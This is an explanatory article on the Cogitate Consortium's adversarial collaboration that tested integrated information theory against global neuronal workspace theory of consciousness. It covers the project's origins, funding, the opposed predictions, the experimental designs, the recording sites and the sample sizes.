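# The Cogitate Consortium: how a test between two theories of consciousness was founded, funded and designed

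## Bringing two rival theories together and paying for the test

The Cogitate Consortium is a group of laboratories that tested two theories of consciousness against each other, in experiments that the theories' own advocates helped to design. One theory, integrated information theory (IIT), originated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The best-known advocate of the other, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), is Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive scientist at the Collège de France in Paris. Lucia Melloni of the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University and Michael Pitts of Reed College in Oregon lead the consortium. The project grew out of a workshop in 2018 and was funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a philanthropic organisation in the Bahamas. The main results, published in *Nature*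 in April 2025, supported parts of each theory and went against others. The foundation had already described this mixed outcome in *COGITATE* (2025), based on the preprint.

### Two theories that start from opposite ends

"Consciousness" here means subjective experience, what it is like to see a face or feel a pain. Much of the laboratory work on it is a search for the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC), the minimal set of neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for a given experience. IIT and GNWT place the NCC in different parts of the brain. The project's study protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), describes both theories. Its senior authors are Dehaene, Tononi and Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch, so neither theory is described only by its rivals.

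GNWT is a theory about what the brain does with information. Many specialised circuits work in parallel and unconsciously. A content becomes conscious when the activity that codes for it crosses a threshold and spreads suddenly, in a burst known as ignition, through a network of neurons with long-range connections. This network, the workspace, amplifies the content and makes it available to other systems across the brain. It includes parietal, temporal and cingulate areas, but the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the frontal lobes, is central. Dehaene also thinks of the workspace as a bottleneck, because one content has to leave before another can enter.

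Tononi starts from experience and works towards the brain. He holds that every experience exists for its own subject, has structure, is specific, is unified and has definite borders. From these five "axioms", IIT's proponents derive requirements for any physical system that could be conscious. The most important is that the system must have causal power over itself that cannot be reduced to the power of its separate parts. Φ (phi) measures this irreducibility. A network has low Φ if it can be split into pieces that do not affect one another, however many units it has. Koch therefore denies that digital computers could be conscious, whatever they simulate, and thinks some very simple systems have a trace of experience.

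IIT's proponents put the NCC mainly in a "posterior hot zone" of parietal, occipital and lateral temporal cortex because neurons there connect in a grid-like way that ought to yield high Φ. In Quanta Magazine's *Neuroscience Readies for a Showdown Over Consciousness Ideas* (March 2019), Tononi said he was "willing to bet" on this location. The theory's axioms don't specify a brain region, and this extra step from theory to anatomy caused much of the later argument.

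### Why the two seldom met in one experiment

For about two decades, supporters of each theory could collect favourable evidence without challenging the other theory. *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (2022), a survey from Mudrik's laboratory by Itay Yaron, Melloni, Pitts and Mudrik, documents this pattern. In the preprint, Yaron and colleagues (2021) counted 412 experiments in 365 papers, all published between 2001 and 2019, in which researchers interpreted their results in the light of at least one of four leading theories. Only 7% of the experiments tested predictions of more than one theory, and 15% challenged a theory. Researchers set out to test a theory's predictions in 35% of the experiments, while in 41% they introduced the theory afterwards, in the paper's discussion.

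Yaron and colleagues then tested how well an experiment's methods alone could predict which theory it would support. They trained a classifier to name the supported theory or theories from the methods, testing it each time on an experiment it had not seen. It was right 80.34% of the time. Guessing only from how often experiments supported each theory would have been right 67.64% of the time. The methods therefore added about thirteen percentage points, a solid effect but a smaller one than the 80% alone would suggest.

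The strongest clue to which theory an experiment supported was whether it studied the *state* of being conscious (awake as against asleep or under anaesthesia, say) or the *content* of consciousness (seeing a picture as against missing it). Of the experiments supporting IIT, 79% studied states, while 73% of those supporting GNWT studied contents. Another clue was whether participants had to report what they experienced. They did not in 85% of the experiments supporting IIT, but did in 58% of those supporting GNWT. The two clues overlap, since people under anaesthesia cannot report anything.

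Yaron and colleagues worried that this reflected bias. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans drew a milder conclusion in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, a commentary on the survey. He suggested that the theories may address different aspects of consciousness, which would lead their supporters to choose different experiments. That would be a harder problem for anyone planning a test between them, because better methods can remove a bias, but two theories of different things might both survive any fair test. Three of the survey's four authors lead the Cogitate project, which was already under way when they published it, so they had a stake in the survey's conclusions. Their counts still clearly show that direct comparisons were rare.

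### Adversarial collaboration and the eclipse of 1919

As a remedy, the foundation chose adversarial collaboration, a method that began in psychology. People who hold opposing views agree beforehand on an experiment and on what each view predicts, and a neutral third party usually runs the experiment. The psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman did the most to establish the practice, in the 1990s and 2000s, as an alternative to what he jokingly called "angry science", in which each side attacks the other's facts and methods from a distance.

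Kahneman advised the Cogitate team early on. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, he told them not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if they clearly favoured one theory. "People don't change their minds" is also the motto of his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. If he was right, a signed prediction is mainly useful to other people, who can hold the theorist to it.

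Dawid Potgieter, the programme officer who ran the effort, described the foundation's more ambitious model in *Want To Accelerate Scientific Breakthroughs?* (2020). In May 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington used a solar eclipse to measure how far the Sun's gravity bends the light of distant stars, and the result favoured Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's. Potgieter wanted neuroscience to have a similar test between theories.

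Like the eclipse test of Einstein's theory, the project looks for one observation on which two theories disagree. But the comparison is too generous to the project in two ways. Einstein's theory gave a number for the bending of light, whereas neither IIT nor GNWT predicts anything so exact about a brain scan. The eclipse test also wasn't really a collaboration between adversaries, since Newton had died almost two centuries earlier. The idea of having rival theorists sign off on the predictions comes from Kahneman.

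### From Seattle to Chicago

Koch hosted the founding workshop in March 2018 at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, where he was president and chief scientist. The consortium recalls in *For a transparent and responsible community of scientists and publishers* that Potgieter was then still "playing with the idea" of a funding initiative built on adversarial collaboration. The foundation's programme page, *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, lists fourteen people at the meeting: Koch, Potgieter, Tononi, Dehaene, Melloni, Mudrik and Pitts; the philosophers David Chalmers, Francis Fallon and William Jaworski; and the scientists Hakwan Lau, Hal Blumenfeld, Heather Berlin and Cyriel Pennartz.

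They also discussed a third theory, higher-order theory, which Lau defends. According to this theory, a sensory representation becomes conscious only when the mind does something further with it, such as forming a representation of that representation. The final project did not include higher-order theory. In October 2019 New York University hosted a separate workshop that set it against first-order theories, according to which sensory processing is enough for consciousness, and the foundation funded the resulting study in November 2020.

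In a feature article excerpted on the website Ethical Psychology, Melloni recalled that the theorists at the Seattle meeting kept proposing experiments "for which they already knew the expected results". She ended up as the go-between. Over the following months, she, Mudrik and Pitts worked with the theorists to specify the experiments, recording methods and sample sizes. They preregistered these plans, filing a time-stamped record before examining any data.

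Potgieter wanted to reduce the number of theories of consciousness. By his count there were a dozen or so, mostly incompatible, and scientists are rewarded more for defending a theory than for finding out that it is false. He compared the foundation's task to that of a doctor who rules out some diagnoses before ordering every test. He told BBC Science Focus that he would call the initiative a success "if we kill off one theory". He told Quanta Magazine that if the mystery of consciousness would otherwise take a hundred years to solve, he hoped to cut that to fifty.

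IIT and GNWT were tested first because they yielded testable predictions that contradicted each other, and because Dehaene and Tononi were willing "to put themselves on the line". Potgieter made it a condition that the leaders of both theories sign off the protocol and acknowledge that its predictions represented their theories accurately. In his 2020 article he described a stricter condition for funding, under which the proponents also had to agree in advance on the rules for deciding whether a theory had been falsified.

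By March 2019 the researchers had a design and the proposal was under review. The foundation funded it in May. The project launched publicly in October at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Chicago, 100 years after Eddington used an eclipse to test general relativity.

Such agreement was not guaranteed. Five of the six workshops that the foundation lists led to a funded study. At the other, held at the University of Arizona in January 2020, supporters of IIT and of a quantum theory of consciousness developed by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff failed to find a suitable experiment.

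### The money

At the time of the launch, the foundation had committed $20 million to the whole initiative, Accelerating Research on Consciousness. An earlier version of the foundation's programme page of the same name lists that figure and up to five large projects. The current version lists $30 million.

The contest between IIT and GNWT took about $5 million of this. Sara Reardon (2019), in *‘Outlandish’ competition seeks the brain’s source of consciousness*, a news report in *Science*, gave that sum as the cost of the experiments, and Potgieter repeated it in 2020. In the study protocol, Melloni and colleagues list three grants:

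- **TWCF0389, to Melloni**, ran from September 2019 to August 2024 and covered the two main studies. The Templeton World Charity Foundation leaves the amount blank on its page for the grant.
- **TWCF0378, to Mudrik**, was worth $191,022 and ran from January 2019 to May 2020. The foundation's page for it, *Pilot Study for a Novel Paradigm to Study Consciousness*, describes the development of a video game for one of the experiments.
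- **TWCF0345, to Pitts**, has no published amount that could be found.

The exact breakdown of the $5 million is therefore unclear, as is whether it includes all three grants. Most of it probably went through Melloni's grant, because Potgieter listed the project as a single "$5M active grant" in slides from 2021, and Mudrik's had expired by then.

The foundation gave less to later collaborations. It gave $3,499,941 to *Testing Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*, which tests the same two theories in animals, and $3,599,999 to a study that tests IIT against predictive processing, a family of accounts in which perception depends on the brain's predictions about its input. It also funded other work by the Cogitate leaders. Mudrik received $257,967 for *Developing The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) Community Hub*, and the Templeton World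 Charity Foundation (2022) announced eight smaller grants, two of which went to projects that Pitts directed.

The protocol includes a standard declaration that the funders had no role in designing the study, collecting or analysing the data, or deciding to publish. There is no reason to doubt this for the choice of pictures, brain measurements and statistics. But the foundation did decide that the research would take the form of a contest, so a researcher who thought IIT and GNWT should not be competing could not have won this grant. The foundation also had its programme officer present when planning began, and it released the money only once the rivals had agreed on terms.

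### Who did what, and what the theorists agreed to concede

Melloni, Mudrik and Pitts were intermediaries between the two camps. According to the list of contributions published with *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), all three developed the experimental framework and the structure of the consortium, raised the funds, managed the project and wrote the first draft of the paper. They divided the supervision. Melloni oversaw the pilot studies and helped to lead the recordings from electrodes inside patients' skulls. Mudrik supported the team that used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and Pitts supported the team that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen.

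Dehaene represented GNWT, and Tononi, Koch and the neurologist Melanie Boly represented IIT. They helped conceive the experiments, developed the predictions with the leaders, and later discussed the draft paper. Reardon wrote that Dehaene and Tononi were not to take part in collecting or interpreting the data.

The theorists were less separate from the testing than that suggests. In their protocol, Melloni and colleagues put "the two theory leaders" on the data analysis team, alongside the three project leaders and a panel of experts on methods. Boly, one of IIT's three proponents, also advised on methods and was a principal investigator at the Wisconsin site, which recorded from patients. This doesn't show that anyone distorted a result, and the consortium's list credits the main analyses to other people. But it means the safeguards depended on preregistration and the number of independent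 people examining the data as much as on keeping the theorists out.

Reardon reported that each theorist agreed to admit he had been wrong, "at least to some extent", if the results appeared to disprove his theory. Tononi doubted at the time that the experiments could rule out every aspect of IIT, but he said they could "make our life more difficult".

### The doubts of 2019

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, did not expect a clear verdict. He told Quanta Magazine that GNWT is mostly about function, meaning how information becomes available for thought and action, whereas IIT is about the character of experience itself. They "may even be trying to explain different things". He also told Reardon that IIT was too philosophical to test directly. The ConTraSt figures, which came out two years later, fit rather well with his complaint that the theories may have different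 aims. Seth still applauded the prospect of rivals working together, and in May 2020 he took part in the foundation's workshop on IIT and predictive processing.

Koch replied, "Of course it's testable." He pointed to trials in which researchers stimulate the brains of patients with impaired consciousness, or of people under anaesthesia, and find patterns of response that fit IIT. Tononi and his collaborators also cite a tool from their work that assesses consciousness in brain-damaged patients. These achievements only partly answer the objection, because a measure that tracks whether a person is conscious can be useful even if the theory that inspired it is wrong about why anyone is conscious.

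Lau, more specifically, dismissed IIT as "armchair theorizing" and argued that the theory does not imply that consciousness is located in the back of the brain; its advocates merely think it likely. Testing IIT with current methods, he said, would take many additional assumptions. The protocol largely supports him. In it, Melloni and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, call the posterior location an "auxiliary prediction" of IIT, and none of their five predictions involves measuring Φ. Tononi did say that IIT would be "very much in trouble" if the back of the brain turned out to have high Φ and yet no association with consciousness, but the Cogitate experiments could not produce that finding. IIT's advocates could always blame a bad result on the anatomical guess rather than the axioms.

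Fallon, a philosopher at St. John's University in New York who was part of the project, thought it was a good-faith attempt. But he would be surprised if new data were fundamentally inconsistent with either theory, because both had already taken shape around the existing evidence. Melloni had met the same problem in Seattle, where theorists proposed experiments whose results they already knew.

Tononi conceded that the theories were still under construction and far apart, and that their predictions "aren't as precise as in physics", so a definite outcome might be too much to ask. But he argued that one has to start with what one has, and that the exercise "forces the theories to say something specific". Mudrik made the same case in 2025, after the results were in. She counted the predictions themselves as progress, even before anyone had scanned a brain, because the theorists had to name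 particular areas, whereas "front versus back" had once been enough.

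## Turning the theories into opposed predictions and two experiments

In the study protocol, Melloni and colleagues replaced "front versus back" with five points on which the theories disagree about conscious vision. Some concern *decoding*, which means training a computer classifier to tell from brain activity what a person is seeing. Others concern *synchrony*, which means that the rhythms of two brain regions keep in step. Neuroscientists take this as a sign that the regions are communicating.

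| Point of disagreement | GNWT's prediction and reason | IIT's prediction and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where the NCC lies | In prefrontal and parietal areas together with high-level sensory cortex, because experience is the broadcast of a content across this network | Mainly in the posterior hot zone, because the grid-like wiring there ought to yield the highest Φ |
| Where content can be decoded | In the PFC as well as in high-level sensory areas, because a content is conscious when all of them share it | Best in posterior cortex, because a content is a structure within the system and not a message to send elsewhere |
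| How activity runs over time | In a short burst when a content enters and another when it ends, because the workspace needs updating only when something changes | Without a break for as long as the experience lasts, because the experience is identical to the causal structure that the neurons form |
| What activity before a stimulus does | High prefrontal and parietal activity makes people more likely to miss the stimulus, because the workspace already holds something else | High excitability or synchrony in posterior cortex makes people more likely to see it, because the state of these areas settles what one sees |
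| Which regions synchronise | The PFC and the area specialised for the kind of thing seen, because they share the content over a long distance | That specialised area and early visual cortex (V1 and V2), because causal relations between them bind the parts of the experience together |

GNWT's prediction about timing is the least intuitive of these. It draws on the idea that the brain keeps an internal model of the scene and corrects it only when sensory input is unexpected. A picture that doesn't change is unexpected only when it first appears, so the workspace should ignite about a quarter of a second later and then fall quiet. While the picture remains, the brain would keep its content in an "activity-silent" form, through temporary changes in the strength of synapses instead of continuous firing, as some researchers have proposed for working memory. When the picture vanishes, the model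 is wrong again, and a second ignition should correct it if the person notices the change.

The quiet stretch is awkward for GNWT because the person goes on seeing the picture, yet Melloni and colleagues describe the stored model as "non-conscious" in the protocol. ARC-COGITATE, another name for the consortium, explained in its 2025 paper that experience can be continuous even though the updates are not, because each update covers the time until the next. This explanation is coherent, but it leaves open how a picture that a person is still seeing differs from one that the brain has only stored.

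IIT holds that an experience is identical to a causal structure, so the structure has to last exactly as long as the experience does, and there is no such gap to explain. This prediction follows from the theory much more directly than the claim about the back of the brain does.

Several of the five disagreements are also milder than they look. GNWT requires content in the PFC but expects it in high-level sensory areas too, while IIT requires only that posterior cortex be the best place to find it. A strong signal at the back and a weaker one at the front would therefore fit both theories. So would a face-specialised region that synchronised with both the PFC and early visual cortex. Each theory was mostly at risk from the failure of its own prediction, GNWT if content were missing from the PFC and IIT if posterior activity faded while the person was still looking.

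### Testing the anatomy and leaving the core alone

ARC-COGITATE distinguishes a theory's mathematical or computational core (integrated information for IIT, the global workspace for GNWT) from the brain regions that its proponents think implement it. The cores are the most distinctive parts of the theories, but they are too hard to test directly, so the consortium tested these predictions about the regions instead.

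Working out IIT's Φ requires knowing how a system would respond to every possible disturbance of its state. Thirty neurons that can each be on or off have more than a billion joint states, and the posterior cortex contains billions of neurons. GNWT's core claim is about what the rest of the brain can do with a piece of information. A scanner can pick up face-related activity in the PFC, but that doesn't show that other systems are using the information.

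The consortium then narrowed the brain areas further, to those where the theories differ most. GNWT's workspace and IIT's hot zone both include parietal cortex, so activity there would not favor either theory. The consortium therefore used the PFC to represent GNWT and posterior cortex to represent IIT.

ARC-COGITATE acknowledges two drawbacks of this choice. The first is that theorists whose predictions fail can revise their theory's anatomical claims and keep its core. A supporter of GNWT could move the hub of the workspace from the PFC towards parietal or temporal areas, and a supporter of IIT could redraw the hot zone. The second is that other theories make similar anatomical claims. Some higher-order theories predict conscious content in the PFC, and local recurrency theories, which explain visual experience by feedback loops within visual cortex, predict it at the back of the brain.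 A successful prediction about either region would therefore support more than one theory.

IIT could survive a failed prediction about location more easily than GNWT, because its proponents had labelled the posterior location an auxiliary prediction from the start. GNWT's advocates have always given the PFC a central role, and a workspace theory without it would be noticeably different. The prediction about duration partly offsets this imbalance, because moving the hot zone a few centimetres would not help IIT if no region stayed active throughout an experience. IIT's defenders could still question whether the recorded activity tracks the causal structure they have in mind.

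Researchers can also test IIT closer to its core by asking about the character of experience. Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) do this in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, part of the foundation's later contest between IIT and predictive processing. They derive opposed predictions about how space looks around the blind spot, the patch of each eye's visual field where the retina has no receptors. Tononi and Boly are among the co-authors. The Cogitate experiments include no such test.

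### Experiment 1: pictures that everyone sees

A person who sees a picture and reports it also pays attention to it, makes a decision, remembers it and presses a button. If researchers only compare reported pictures with missed ones, they find the brain activity behind all of these processes and may mistake it for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC). Melloni and colleagues reasoned that a true correlate should appear whatever the person's task, so they varied the task and kept the pictures the same.

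The pictures are greyscale faces, objects, letters and "false fonts", which are meaningless symbols that look like letters. Each category has 20 members. The subject is shown from the front half the time, and from 30 degrees to the left or right otherwise. Each picture appears alone in the middle of the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, followed by a blank screen for the rest of the two-second trial. All the pictures are easy to see.

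Khalaf, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, describe how a block of trials runs in the brain scanner:

1. For five seconds the screen shows two targets, say one particular face and one particular object. The participant has to press a button whenever either appears, from any angle.
2. Between 17 and 19 pictures follow, one at a time. One to three of them are targets.
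3. Eight more are other faces and objects. They are relevant to the task, since the participant has to check them against the targets, but they call for no response.
4. The remaining eight are letters and false fonts, which the participant can ignore.

In other blocks the targets are a letter and a false font, and the faces and objects become the pictures to ignore. The same picture of a face is therefore relevant to the task in some blocks and irrelevant in others.

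This lets the researchers sort brain areas by what they respond to. An area that responds only to targets is probably involved in carrying out the task. One that responds to all relevant pictures but no irrelevant ones is probably involved in attention. An area that responds to faces whether or not they are relevant to the task is a candidate for the NCC. It is only a candidate because early stages of vision that lead up to experience would produce the same result, so the method is better at ruling areas out than at confirming them. Melloni and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the NCC for this reason.

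The decoding analysis applies the same idea to patterns of activity. A classifier trained to tell faces from objects in the blocks where both are relevant might rely on signs of the task, such as the effort of comparing a face with the target face. So the researchers test it on faces and objects from the other blocks, where nobody is looking for either. If it still works, it must have learned something that the two conditions share. They also train on irrelevant pictures and test on relevant ones.

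The researchers never use a classifier to distinguish faces from letters. In any block, only one of the two is relevant to the task, so a classifier could tell them apart by task relevance alone.

Two doubts remain about this separation of seeing from doing. The first is that participants might not really see the pictures they can ignore. To check, the researchers gave a separate group a surprise memory test, and people remembered the irrelevant pictures about as well, and as confidently, as the relevant ones. The second doubt is harder to remove, because people may have to recognise a face as a face before they can ignore it. ARC-COGITATE concedes that some task-related processing of category could therefore remain. Orientation avoids this problem because no task depends on which way a face is looking, yet people plainly see it. That makes it a cleaner test of whether a region carries conscious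 content.

Critics might object that an experiment in which people see every picture studies picture processing rather than consciousness. ARC-COGITATE replies that the aim was to challenge the two theories, not to discover the neural correlates of consciousness. If a theory claims that some brain process is necessary for experience, one clear experience without that process counts against it. This reply justifies counting a failed prediction against a theory, but it gives less support for counting a successful one in its favor, because a process that accompanies every visible picture might also occur when people miss one. Clear pictures have another advantage, according to Khalaf and colleagues, because a faint stimulus can't explain the absence of a predicted signal.

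### One face, for a second and a half

In a block where the targets are a letter and a false font, for example, a face appears for 1.5 seconds. The participant sees it, has no reason to respond, and then sees a blank screen. Melloni and colleagues compare activity in four time windows, measured from when the face appears.

| Window | On the screen | GNWT: activity in the PFC | IIT: activity in the posterior hot zone |
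|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 s | Face | Burst | Active, specific to the face |
| 0.8–1.0 s | Face | Quiet | Active, specific to the face |
| 1.3–1.5 s | Face | Quiet | Active, specific to the face |
| 1.8–2.0 s | Blank | Burst | Response to the face over |

The protocol gives the second window as "800–100 ms", evidently a misprint for 800 to 1,000.

The fourth window falls 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face disappears, when GNWT predicts a second burst. For a face shown for only half a second, that burst would come 0.8 to 1.0 seconds after the face appears, when posterior activity would already have ended. In that window, GNWT therefore predicts more PFC activity for the short face than for the long one, while IIT predicts more posterior activity for the long face. Using three durations makes the test stricter because an area that responds slowly to any picture, however long it lasts, would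 produce neither pattern.

The researchers also examine what the activity contains, by training a classifier at one moment of the trial and testing it at all the others. IIT predicts that a classifier trained to recognise the face at 0.4 seconds should still recognise it from posterior activity at 0.9 and 1.4 seconds. GNWT predicts that a classifier trained on the first burst in the PFC should fail during the silence and work again during the second burst. This last prediction is a little strange, because by then the face has gone and the new content is a blank screen. In the 2025 paper, the consortium judged GNWT here mainly by the strength of activity, because content that returns at the end of a stimulus is difficult to detect reliably.

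The protocol isn't quite consistent about the second burst. When introducing the predictions, Melloni and colleagues say that GNWT expects it if the person notices the picture disappear. In the analysis plan, they say that ignition follows the start of the picture and "possibly also" its end. The hedge matters because the second burst is what sets GNWT's account apart, whereas any theory on which the PFC responds to new pictures would predict the first.

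Both accounts also depend on the participant continuing to experience the face for the full 1.5 seconds. Melloni and colleagues considered this a safe assumption because nothing else on the screen competed with the face and an eye tracker confirmed that people kept looking at it.

The face also serves to test the prediction about synchrony. According to GNWT, the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, should synchronize briefly with the PFC at around the time of ignition. According to IIT, this area should be synchronized with V1 and V2 throughout. For an object, the same predictions apply to the lateral occipital cortex.

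### Experiment 2: a game that makes people miss things

Participants see every picture in Experiment 1, so it cannot show how the brain differs when a person fails to see something. Researchers often make a picture invisible by weakening it or showing it very briefly, but then the seen and unseen pictures differ physically. The COGITATE Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* explains that the researchers wanted people to miss pictures under more natural conditions, with the physical input intact. They used inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else.

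The distraction is a video game in which the player moves a glowing orb along the bottom of the screen to collect falling disks of the same colour and avoid the others. The game gets harder or easier depending on how well the player is doing. Behind the disks, four squares rotate. Every three to six seconds (slightly less often in the fMRI version), a face or an object may appear on one of the squares, while scrambled textures appear on the other three. The picture stays at full contrast for a quarter of a second and fades over the next quarter. On some trials no picture appears.

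Every 9 to 18 seconds, or after roughly one trial in three, the game stops and an arrow points to one of the squares. The player answers yes or no to whether a picture was just there. The arrow makes it less likely that a player who saw the picture will forget it before answering. In some of these probes, called catches, the arrow points to a square that had no picture. Catches show how often a player says yes without having seen anything.

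Afterwards the participants watch a replay of the same display, but this time they are told to ignore the game and look out for the pictures. They press a button only for faces in four runs and only for objects in another four. Nearly everyone in the pilot studies saw nearly all the pictures this way. The replay provides clearly seen versions of the pictures from the game, and researchers can train a classifier on these and use it to look for the same content during the game.

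This experiment tests two groups of predictions, one of which is about brain activity before the stimulus. People sometimes see a picture and sometimes miss one of the same kind, so the researchers can compare the activity just before each. GNWT predicts more PFC activity before the pictures that people miss, while IIT predicts that posterior areas will be more excitable or better synchronised before the pictures that people see.

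The other group concerns ignition as a threshold. For the first 250 milliseconds, GNWT predicts little or no difference between seen and missed pictures, since the early stages of vision process both. After that, activity in the PFC should rise only for seen pictures, and between about 300 and 500 milliseconds a classifier should be able to decode their content from that activity. A missed picture may cause at most a short early flicker of activity, which Melloni and colleagues call a "failed ignition". IIT makes no prediction about when the responses to seen and missed pictures should start to differ.

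A difference in the PFC would not refute IIT, though. Players have to report on the pictures, and IIT's proponents accept that reporting may involve the PFC. The replay reduces this problem because it includes pictures that people see without pressing a button. But they are still looking for pictures and deciding whether to respond, so Experiment 2 separates seeing from the task less cleanly than Experiment 1 does.

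### Finding players who miss enough

The comparison needs enough seen and unseen trials from each person, so Melloni and colleagues set a minimum of 30 of each for every kind of picture with MEG, and 20 of each with fMRI. Pilot studies had shown that people vary widely in how much they notice, so volunteers for these two methods first played part of the game with 50 probes. Forty followed a face or object and ten were catches. To pass, a volunteer had to report between 5 and 32 of the 40 pictures, and claim to see a picture on no more than four of the ten catches. The screening came before recruitment for Experiment 1, so it also affected who took part in that experiment. Patients with electrodes in their brains were exempt because there are too few of them to turn any away.

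The limit on false reports is lenient. Someone who paid no attention to the squares and said yes at random to 40% of the probes would pass about 63% of the time. Participants also had to do well in the replay, which shows that they could find the pictures when they looked for them, but not that they answered carefully during the game.

Counting a "no" as unseen has a deeper problem. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) reports a large set of experiments in which people who denied noticing a stimulus could, as a group, still report its location, colour and shape better than chance. They also leaned towards saying that they had noticed nothing. Those observers were naive and didn't expect the stimulus, whereas Cogitate's players knew that questions were coming, and the catch probes give some measure of how readily each player says yes. But catch probes can't show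 which trials were ones where a player half saw a face and answered no. If there were many such trials, a classifier might find the content of supposedly unseen faces in the PFC. That would look like evidence against GNWT even if the players had been faintly conscious of every one of those faces.

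## Collecting the data in neutral laboratories under a registered plan

Both experiments depend on knowing where and when brain activity occurs. No single method measures both well across the whole human brain, so the consortium used three.

fMRI is best for location. Blood brings extra oxygen to places where neurons have been active, and the scanners in this project mapped it across the whole brain every 1.5 seconds, in cubes two millimetres wide. But the blood supply takes several seconds to respond. A scan can show that a patch of the PFC reacted to a face, but not whether it did so in a burst at 0.4 seconds.

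MEG covers the whole brain and is far better for timing, because its helmet of 306 sensors takes a reading a thousand times a second. Researchers must estimate where in the head the magnetic fields arose, and many arrangements of sources would produce the same readings. The estimate can therefore wrongly place part of a strong signal from visual cortex in the PFC.

Intracranial electroencephalography (iEEG) measures brain activity precisely in both space and time. It uses electrodes that surgeons have placed on or inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Its coverage is limited because it records only from tissue close to an electrode.

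If the iEEG electrodes detect no trace of some content in the PFC, a supporter of GNWT could reply that none of them was in the right place. fMRI can check this because it covers the whole PFC. If MEG does find the content there, a supporter of IIT could suspect that the signal leaked from visual cortex. iEEG can check this because its electrodes record directly from the PFC. According to ARC-COGITATE, the theory leaders agreed before data collection to combine the three methods, which makes it harder for them to blame the instruments afterwards.

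Combining the methods still leaves gaps in the data. Liu, Ferrante and colleagues (2026) point out in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* that different people took part with each method, so fMRI and MEG data can't be compared within the same person. The consortium also did not record single neurons. According to ARC-COGITATE, the hope is that the separate animal studies will fill this gap.

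### Six laboratories or seven

Yale University and the Donders Institute in Nijmegen collected the fMRI data. The University of Birmingham and Peking University collected the MEG data. New York University (NYU), Harvard and the University of Wisconsin–Madison collected the iEEG data. These seven institutions match the number that COGITATE gives on its website, but in the protocol Melloni and colleagues refer to six "theory-impartial" laboratories and name five medical centres for iEEG alone.

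The Harvard laboratory worked with patients at two hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Boston Children's. Johns Hopkins appears in the protocol but not among the sites in the 2025 paper.

Wisconsin is probably the laboratory missing from the six. Melloni and colleagues planned for two laboratories per method, with 25 patients at each of the two iEEG sites. The first version of the registered plan, *Preregistration file* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), has thirteen authors. They include an investigator from each of the other six laboratories, but not Melanie Boly, who headed the recordings at Wisconsin. If so, the protocol's claim of impartiality did not cover the one site run by a proponent of IIT.

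### Planned and actual numbers

Melloni and colleagues planned for each laboratory to test two and a half times as many people as is common in the field. They took 20 people as typical for fMRI and MEG and 10 for iEEG, so each fMRI or MEG laboratory was to test 50 volunteers and each iEEG laboratory 25 patients. With two laboratories per method and two experiments, they planned 500 recordings in total. The numbers in the 2025 paper for Experiment 1 compare with the plan as follows.

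| Method | Planned | Recruited | Kept after checks | Used to choose methods | Used to test predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 100 | 120 | 108 | 35 | 73 |
| MEG | 100 | 102 | 97 | 32 | 65 |
| iEEG | 50 | 34 | 32 | No split | Up to 32, depending on the analysis |

The total of 256 people slightly exceeds the planned 250, but the iEEG group was about a third smaller than planned. Most of the fMRI participants who were excluded had moved too much in the scanner.

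Sample size matters more than usual in this project because a failed prediction counts against a theory, which is fair only if the experiment would probably have detected the predicted effect. The probability of detecting an effect that exists is called *power*. Melloni and colleagues put it at over 90% for a medium-sized effect, even if a fifth of the data proved unusable. "Medium" here means a Cohen's d of 0.5, where the average difference between two conditions is half the standard deviation of that difference across people.

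They do not show their working. A fresh calculation, which is not the consortium's own, gives the following for a two-sided test at the 5% level that compares two conditions in the same people:

- **80 people**, the number left from 100 after losing a fifth, give about 99% power.
- **40 people**, the number left in half of that sample or in a single laboratory, give about 87%.

The claim of "over 90%" power is therefore true of the full sample for fMRI or MEG, but not of the half that Melloni and colleagues planned to set aside for replication. The consortium actually set aside two thirds. By the same calculation, the MEG test, with 65 people, has about 98% power, and the fMRI test, with 73, has about 99%. For a smaller effect (d = 0.3), the power of the MEG test falls to roughly two thirds, so failing to find an effect of that size would be weak evidence against either theory.

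None of this applies to iEEG, because the calculation assumes that every participant provides a measurement of the same thing, while surgeons place electrodes wherever a patient's treatment requires. One patient may have dozens in the temporal lobe and none in the PFC. ARC-COGITATE therefore pooled all patients' electrodes into a single "super participant" for the decoding analysis, with 583 electrodes in posterior areas and 576 in the PFC.

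The electrode coverage is exceptionally good for this kind of research, but uneven. For the analysis of connections between regions, the team had 472 electrodes in the PFC and only 12 in V1 and V2, the early visual areas that matter most to IIT's prediction about synchrony. Only four patients contributed to the comparison between face-selective areas and V1/V2, while 19 contributed to the comparison with the PFC. The team also can't learn how much people differ from one another by using more electrodes in the same few patients.

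### From the recording room to the analysis

As a first safeguard, the consortium used at least two sites for each method, with separate participants, equipment and staff. If a result depended on one laboratory's practices, it should then differ between sites.

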